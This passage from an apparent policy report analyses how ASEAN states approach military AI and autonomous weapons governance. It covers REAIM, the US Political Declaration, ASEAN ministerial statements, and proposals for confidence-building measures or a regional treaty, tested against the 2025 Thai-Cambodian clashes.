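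Governments may also have different priorities. In a campaign paper, Stop Killer Robots (2021) warned against treating Southeast Asia as a bloc. It argued that the Philippines examines almost any treaty for its effect on migrant workers, while Thailand cares about enforcement because of its history of fighting cross-border crime. If this is right, the Philippines might press for protection of foreign civilians in war zones, and Thailand for controls that stop smugglers from getting autonomous drones. Neither concern fits easily into the Geneva debate about human control, and a government has less reason to send a delegation when its main concern is not on the agenda.

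Liu mainly argued that states that stay out of the talks let others write the rules, including the countries that make and sell the weapons. An importer such as Indonesia could find that a drone it has already bought needs new safeguards, or that the definition exempts a system it fears in a neighbour's hands. But attending two weeks of meetings a year in Geneva, and having lawyers and engineers prepare for them, is a real burden for a small ministry, and the November outcome won't have persuaded many that the effort brings quick results.

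### Singapore's part in REAIM

Singapore is also the Southeast Asian state most closely involved in REAIM. It endorsed the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action. It also hosted the Asian consultations before the Seoul summit and co-hosted the summit itself.

The consultations gave governments that rarely speak in Geneva a chance to discuss military AI closer to home and before a text was final. Singapore's foreign ministry says, probably accurately, that the meeting and the summit helped states discuss the challenges of military AI and how to overcome them responsibly. Officials can attend a consultation, hear the arguments and influence a draft without promising to endorse it, so the 15 countries that attended did not necessarily agree.

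Singapore gave reasons for this activity in a submission to the UN on military AI, which described multilateral institutions and laws as critical to the survival of all states, particularly small ones. Its foreign ministry adds that AI could make attacks more precise and reduce harm to civilians, but could also lead to escalation and miscalculation if poorly governed. As a small country surrounded by larger neighbours, Singapore has obvious grounds to worry about miscalculation. It also has one of the region's most advanced armed forces, and may want to shape rules that would affect its own equipment. That it wants to shape the rules for this reason is an inference, but it fits Teeratanabodee's argument from strategic advantage.

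Singapore also uses different forums for different subjects. It considers the GGE the most appropriate place to discuss autonomous weapons because legal, military and technical experts all attend, and it has used REAIM for military AI more broadly. This roughly matches the division Teeratanabodee wanted. Its weakness is that it leaves software that recommends targets to REAIM's voluntary rules.

At home, Singapore has four principles for military AI, which come closer to a national framework than anything the other five governments told the UN in 2024. Systems should be responsible, reliable, robust and safe. This means each system needs a well-defined use, testing suited to that use, protection against hackers and hostile AI, and a documented development process. The foreign ministry says the principles have informed how Singapore develops, tests and deploys such systems. They fall short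 of the roadmap Teeratanabodee proposed because they contain no deadlines and nothing outsiders can check.

### The Political Declaration

The US-led Political Declaration includes many of the same measures. The November 2023 version has ten, none of which bans any weapon. Besides legal reviews, training, testing and a way to switch systems off, endorsing states agree that senior officials will oversee high-consequence uses, including weapons. They also agree to minimise unintended bias, give each system an explicit, well-defined use, and build it with methods that their own personnel can understand and audit. The first version, from February 2023, included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that clause in the revision.

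By late 2024 Singapore was the only Southeast Asian state to have endorsed the declaration. The declaration overlaps considerably with Singapore's own principles, since both require defined uses, appropriate testing, less bias and a documented design process. Judging from the two texts, endorsement probably required little change to Singapore's policy, and it allowed Singapore to attend the meetings of endorsing states. Singapore's stated reasons for governing military AI also apply to the declaration.

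Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam may have stayed out to avoid siding with Washington. All three avoid formal alliances, and a text drafted in Washington is harder for them to endorse than one that states negotiate at the UN. But the Philippines and Thailand did not endorse it either, though both are US treaty allies, while Singapore, which is not a treaty ally, did. The Philippines wants a binding treaty, so a better guess is that it thinks a voluntary text offers too little. Limited capacity could explain several of the cases, because a ministry without people to carry out legal reviews gains little by promising them.

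Undecided governments now have less reason to hurry to sign the declaration. The US administration that drafted it left office in January 2025, and its successor declined to endorse the REAIM text in A Coruña. The United States has not withdrawn from the declaration by refusing that text, and its preference for a non-binding text in Geneva suggests that it still favours voluntary rules over treaties. But it is now doubtful whether it will put effort into the declaration. If it does not, Singapore loses little, because its own principles do not depend on the declaration. A neighbour that hoped for American help with testing or legal reviews, however, would have gained very little by signing.

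## Could ASEAN agree on rules or confidence-building measures of its own?

ASEAN's ministers have agreed on a good deal of language about military AI, but they have not agreed on any rule that would stop a member from buying or using a particular weapon. Researchers have made four main proposals for going further. The modest ones look feasible within a few years because they use meetings and communication links that ASEAN already has. The eleven members are unlikely to all agree to a binding limit on autonomous weapons, though some could adopt one without the rest.

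### What the ministers have agreed

In a joint statement adopted in Penang on 26 February 2025, ASEAN's defence ministers made four commitments (ASEAN, 2025). They will promote responsible use of AI, on the principle that accountability and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines". They will help one another catch up technically through training, joint research and technology transfer on agreed terms. They will build shared knowledge through ASEAN's existing cyber defence bodies, and they will encourage the ADMM-Plus expert working groups to take up AI.

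Only the commitment to responsible use is mainly about restraint, while the others are largely about getting better at AI. The ministers recognised a need for safeguards on "human judgement and control over the use of force", but in the preamble, which commits nobody to anything. The statement does not mention autonomous weapons and has no prohibition, deadline or way to check what members do. It also treats military AI as a single thing, which was one of Teeratanabodee's complaints about the Call to Action.

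The foreign ministers went further on 9 July 2025. In their Kuala Lumpur communiqué (ASEAN, 2025), they expressed concern that autonomous weapons could start an arms race, make conflict more likely and spread to non-state groups. They also supported continued dialogue towards a "robust, future-proof, and legally-binding instrument". Because ASEAN works by consensus, all ten members at the time accepted this wording. They included Singapore, which has not itself called for a treaty, and Indonesia, Malaysia and Vietnam, whose national positions are unclear. The communiqué is decent evidence that none of them rejects a treaty outright, but a government can support dialogue for years without accepting a limit on its own weapons.

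The defence ministers did not take up this language. Shortly before they met in October 2025, Malaysia's defence minister told reporters that the meetings would adopt a joint statement on AI, according to The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025). The declaration that ASEAN (2025) published on 31 October only welcomes the one from February. The ADMM-Plus ministers met the next day, and their joint statement (ASEAN, 2025) does not mention AI. In November, the region's army chiefs mentioned AI as a tool for disaster relief in a joint statement released by MINDEF (2025), Singapore's defence ministry.

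The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026 and had named AI as a key area for its defence programme, according to Bernama's *Philippines to Push For Practical Defence Cooperation For ASEAN*. Angeles (2026) reports in *Gibo pushes rules-based defense cooperation at ADMM-Plus* that the defence ministers adopted two documents at their meeting in Cebu on 28 October, one on the fiftieth anniversary of a regional friendship treaty and one on the twentieth anniversary of the ADMM itself. These documents may mention AI, but it was not among the three priorities that the Philippine defence secretary announced to the wider meeting the next day, which were international law, continued practical cooperation, and food and energy security.

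### Joint exercises and norms of behaviour

Muhammad Faizal, a research fellow at RSIS, wants ASEAN to work through the ADMM. In a May 2025 RSIS paper, he argued that members have a practical reason to stay united only if ASEAN is useful to them, and that shared technology projects would make it more useful. His examples included drones that carry supplies after a disaster and a chatbot for the ADMM website, which are very different from rules on weapons. He discussed ideas closer to governance that August in RSIS's *AI in Defence* (2025).

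There he proposed starting with exercises. In a maritime exercise, navies could use AI to analyse how vessels behave and predict what their crews intend, and use sea drones to cover large areas. Officers would learn where such tools help and where they mislead, and governments could use the lessons to design confidence-building measures. Faizal suggested giving notice before deploying drones near maritime borders, and a regional consensus on the minimum level of human oversight. He pointed to the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when both sides used loitering munitions and swarms of drones. He warned that governments may order strikes more readily when no pilot is at risk, and that small strikes can grow into a larger conflict.

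This is the most likely of the four proposals to happen, because the defence ministers have already encouraged the working groups to include AI and it requires no new institution. But the ADMM-Plus ministers describe contributions to those groups as "flexible, voluntary, nonbinding", so a navy can ignore lessons it dislikes.

Faizal's proposal for advance notice of drone flights also needs more detail. Singapore announced in August 2025 that its new soldiers would learn to operate drones, and no ministry could announce every flight by every infantry unit. A workable rule might cover only armed or long-range drones within a fixed distance of a boundary. Even that rule would be awkward in disputed waters, because governments disagree about where the boundary lies and a notice could look like a claim to the area.

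Priyandita, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, proposes starting with national measures. Governments would write guidelines on where humans must take part in decisions, especially decisions to use force. Parliaments, civil society and outside experts would oversee how the armed forces and police use AI. ASEAN would also hold regional discussions in which members explain their practices to one another. The model is the UN framework for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. ASEAN is the only regional organisation to have subscribed in principle to the framework's 11 norms.

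That precedent shows that ASEAN can adopt norms when they are general and somebody else has already negotiated them. It gives less reason to expect compliance. Priyandita noted that governments and companies in Southeast Asia are still among the most spied upon in the world, although much of that spying may come from outside the region. Domestic oversight would also be difficult for some members. In Vietnam and Laos, a single party controls the parliament, so a parliamentary review of army software would be unlikely to find fault with the army. Priyandita's plan does cover decision-support systems and police surveillance, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would miss.

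### A code of conduct or a treaty

An author writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, proposed a separate ASEAN code of conduct on military AI. It would set out "clear, non-controversial guidelines" on transparency, accountability and human oversight, and ban high-risk uses. These aims conflict, because guidelines that nobody objects to rarely forbid anything a government wants to do, and members would argue over which uses are high-risk. The author also wanted ASEAN states to use AI to predict where incidents will occur in the South China Sea and increase patrols there. A neighbour might consider that a high-risk use if armed ships were sent towards its fishermen because of a prediction.

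Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, made the most demanding proposal, in the Lowy Institute's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI*. His proposed agreement would ban systems that can select and strike human targets without further oversight, and require a human veto over any lethal action. Members would notify one another of tests and set up a hotline for incidents. They would also suspend the riskiest deployments for at least three to five years while they wrote doctrine and laws.

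Ngô's main argument for a regional limit is that it would let Southeast Asian states decide for themselves when to shoot. Their armies will probably trail the stronger powers in autonomous systems for years, and will import weapons whose software and training manuals reflect the seller's view of that question. This is a good reason for a small state to want a rule early, before it has bought weapons that break it.

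Ngô distinguished weapons that need a person's approval before each shot from weapons that choose a target and leave a person able to abort, and a veto could mean either kind of control. Ngô warned that autonomous systems could cut the time for intervention to seconds, which would make a power to abort nearly useless. The text would therefore need to require approval, or at least a minimum time for review.

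The model for this agreement is the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Southeast Asian states signed it in 1995, and it took effect in 1997. The treaty has a protocol for the nuclear powers, but none of them had signed it by May 2024, according to PIR Center's *Revitalizing the Southeast Asian Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (2024). In July 2025 ASEAN was considering whether to let willing nuclear powers sign one at a time, and a year later ministers were still discussing accession, as Bernama's *Security, Human Rights Top ASEAN Topics During 59th AMM And Related Meetings* reported. ASEAN could therefore probably write its own treaty much faster than it could persuade China or the United States to respect it.

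The comparison also makes the proposal look more achievable than it is. No member had nuclear weapons in 1995, so joining meant giving up little militarily. But the defence ministers acknowledged in February 2025 that their forces were already incorporating AI, and Indonesia and Malaysia have shown interest in loitering munitions.

Ngô's best idea may be to have the treaty take effect once a set number of states have ratified it. It would bind only those states, but a reluctant member could no longer block it.

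### The Thai-Cambodian fighting of 2025

Thailand and Cambodia fought for five days in July 2025 along their disputed land border. Liu reported that armed drones caused damage. An operator may have chosen every target, so the drones were not necessarily autonomous. Ngô imagined a "next round" of clashes involving loitering munitions and ground robots.

On the assumption that soldiers chose the targets, the proposed measures would have applied roughly as follows.

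| Measure | Would it have covered these drones? | Did the two sides have reason to accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of drone deployments | Only if extended from maritime to land borders | In peacetime, perhaps. In combat, notice gives away an attack |
| Norms or a minimum level of human oversight | Yes, if the drones used AI | Yes, since both could say they already complied |
| Code of conduct | Only if it counted armed drones as high-risk | Yes for the principles, probably not for a ban |
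| Human veto and moratorium | The veto would have changed nothing, and the moratorium would not have applied | Yes, while neither depends on such weapons |
| Incident hotline | Yes, for any incident | Yes, because calling commits neither side to anything |

The measures that Thailand and Cambodia could most easily have accepted would have changed little. A general limit on armed drones might have reduced the damage, but it would have weakened Cambodia more. Thailand has fighter jets and used them in July, while Cambodia has none, so cheap drones are one of the few ways Cambodia could strike from the air. Because Thailand could give up some drones and keep its advantage, Cambodia would want the limit to cover jets too, and Thailand would refuse.

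The hotline would have covered the most situations, but ASEAN's defence ministries already had a direct communications link, which the ministers listed among existing confidence-building measures that October. In June 2025 Thailand's prime minister had telephoned Hun Sen, Cambodia's former leader, to calm the dispute. A recording became public, and Thailand's Constitutional Court removed her from office in August over what she had said. After that, Thai politicians would be wary of making such a call. A line between military officers, with an agreed script for incidents, might survive better because it would be less political.

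Thailand and Cambodia accepted outside observers, at least for a time. In October 2025 their prime ministers signed a declaration in Kuala Lumpur, and the two countries agreed terms for a team of observers from ASEAN states to help ensure that the ceasefire held. Thailand suspended the declaration in November after a mine wounded its soldiers, and fighting resumed in December. Both countries belong to the 1997 treaty that bans such mines, but Thailand accused Cambodia of laying new ones, which Cambodia denied. If two governments can't agree on when a mine was laid, even though it can be dug up and photographed, they will have more trouble agreeing on what a drone's software did before the drone exploded.

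### What stands in the way

Under ASEAN's consensus rule, either Thailand or Cambodia could block any limit on drones at borders. A smaller group of states could act without the others, as Ngô suggested, but the states with the least to give up might join first.

ASEAN members' capabilities differ widely. According to Priyandita, Singapore displayed autonomous ground vehicles and drones at an exercise in 2023 and was working on autonomous submarines, while Indonesia was far behind and buying AI-enabled radars. Singapore's defence technology arm has since contracted Oracle for isolated cloud and AI services, according to Modern Diplomacy's *From Malacca to the Sulu Sea, AI is rewriting maritime security*. A moratorium would set Singapore back more than Laos in the short term. But it could also suit Singapore, because a freeze on new deployments tends to preserve the leader's position. Poorer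 members may ask for technology before they accept restrictions on it.

Members also buy from different suppliers. Indonesia's radars come from Thales of France and its surveillance drones from Turkish Aerospace, and Vietnam's frigates carry a Russian gun. A rule on human approval would have to go into contracts with all these suppliers, some of which may refuse to reveal or change their software. A common rule could help, since several buyers making the same demand have more bargaining power than one.

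Alliances cause a different problem. In October 2026 the United States proposed a new defence framework with ASEAN that included closer naval coordination (CNA, *Hegseth proposes 'ambitious' US-ASEAN defence framework at Philippine summit*, 2026). China sent its defence attaché in Manila to the ADMM-Plus meeting that followed. Nine countries sent no defence minister, according to Global Times' *How the Philippines put up barriers to China’s participation in ADMM-Plus* (2026), but Global Times is Chinese state media, and China was quarrelling with the Philippines, the host. Faizal's exercises need these outside powers to cooperate, so ASEAN might do better to try them among its own members first.

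The disagreement is closely tied to the South China Sea. ASEAN and China agreed on a declaration on conduct there in 2002 but still had no full code of conduct in July 2026. That month they repeated their aim of finishing it in 2026 but announced no solution to four core disputes, according to RANE's *ASEAN meetings make little headway on pressing energy and security issues* (2026). An ASEAN code on military AI would be easier to conclude because it would not need China's consent. But it would not restrain Chinese vessels, so the Philippines has little reason to limit its own sea drones. Experts quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Asean urged to address AI threats amid South China Sea tensions* (2025) expected either code to take time.

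Verification would be difficult even between friendly states. An inspector can count missiles, but can't tell from the outside whether a drone needs a pilot's approval or chooses its own targets, and a software update can change which it does. To check, the inspector would need the code, proof that the deployed drones run it, and a way to detect later changes. Few armies would allow that. The nuclear-free zone is easier to verify because international inspectors can account for nuclear material.

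Rules about conduct that neighbours can observe are a partial answer. Malaysia can't tell from a distance whether a human can veto an Indonesian drone's attacks, but its radar may show whether the drone stayed within the area and hours Indonesia announced. Records of who approved each attack could also help after an incident, if the army concerned kept them honestly and agreed to share them.

### A regional roadmap

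The roadmaps that Teeratanabodee proposed in 2023 could be regional as well as national. The application to ASEAN below is an inference from that proposal.

ASEAN has used this format before. In October 2025 the defence ministers adopted a roadmap for the ASEAN Cyber Defence Network, with activities and milestones. In their February statement, they had already named that network as a place to cooperate on AI, so they could add AI milestones to the roadmap without creating a new body. In the first year, each ministry might name a responsible official and describe how it reviews new weapons. In the second, members might agree when to give notice of armed drones near land and sea boundaries, and test the existing communications link with a simulated drone incident. Targeting software would need its own milestone, such as a rule on recording who approved a recommendation.

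The defence ministers meet every year, so they would have a fixed date for comparing progress, which REAIM lacks, but they would have to overcome their usual reluctance to question one another. Singapore could try to start these comparisons, since it took over the ADMM chair on 29 October 2026 and already has its own principles to offer. Its defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, spoke that day of needing "an overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties", in AsiaOne's *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines* (2026). He was talking about defence cooperation in general, but a few members could test drone notices through such ties. The Malacca Strait, where Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand already coordinate patrols, would be an easier place to begin than the Thai-Cambodian border.
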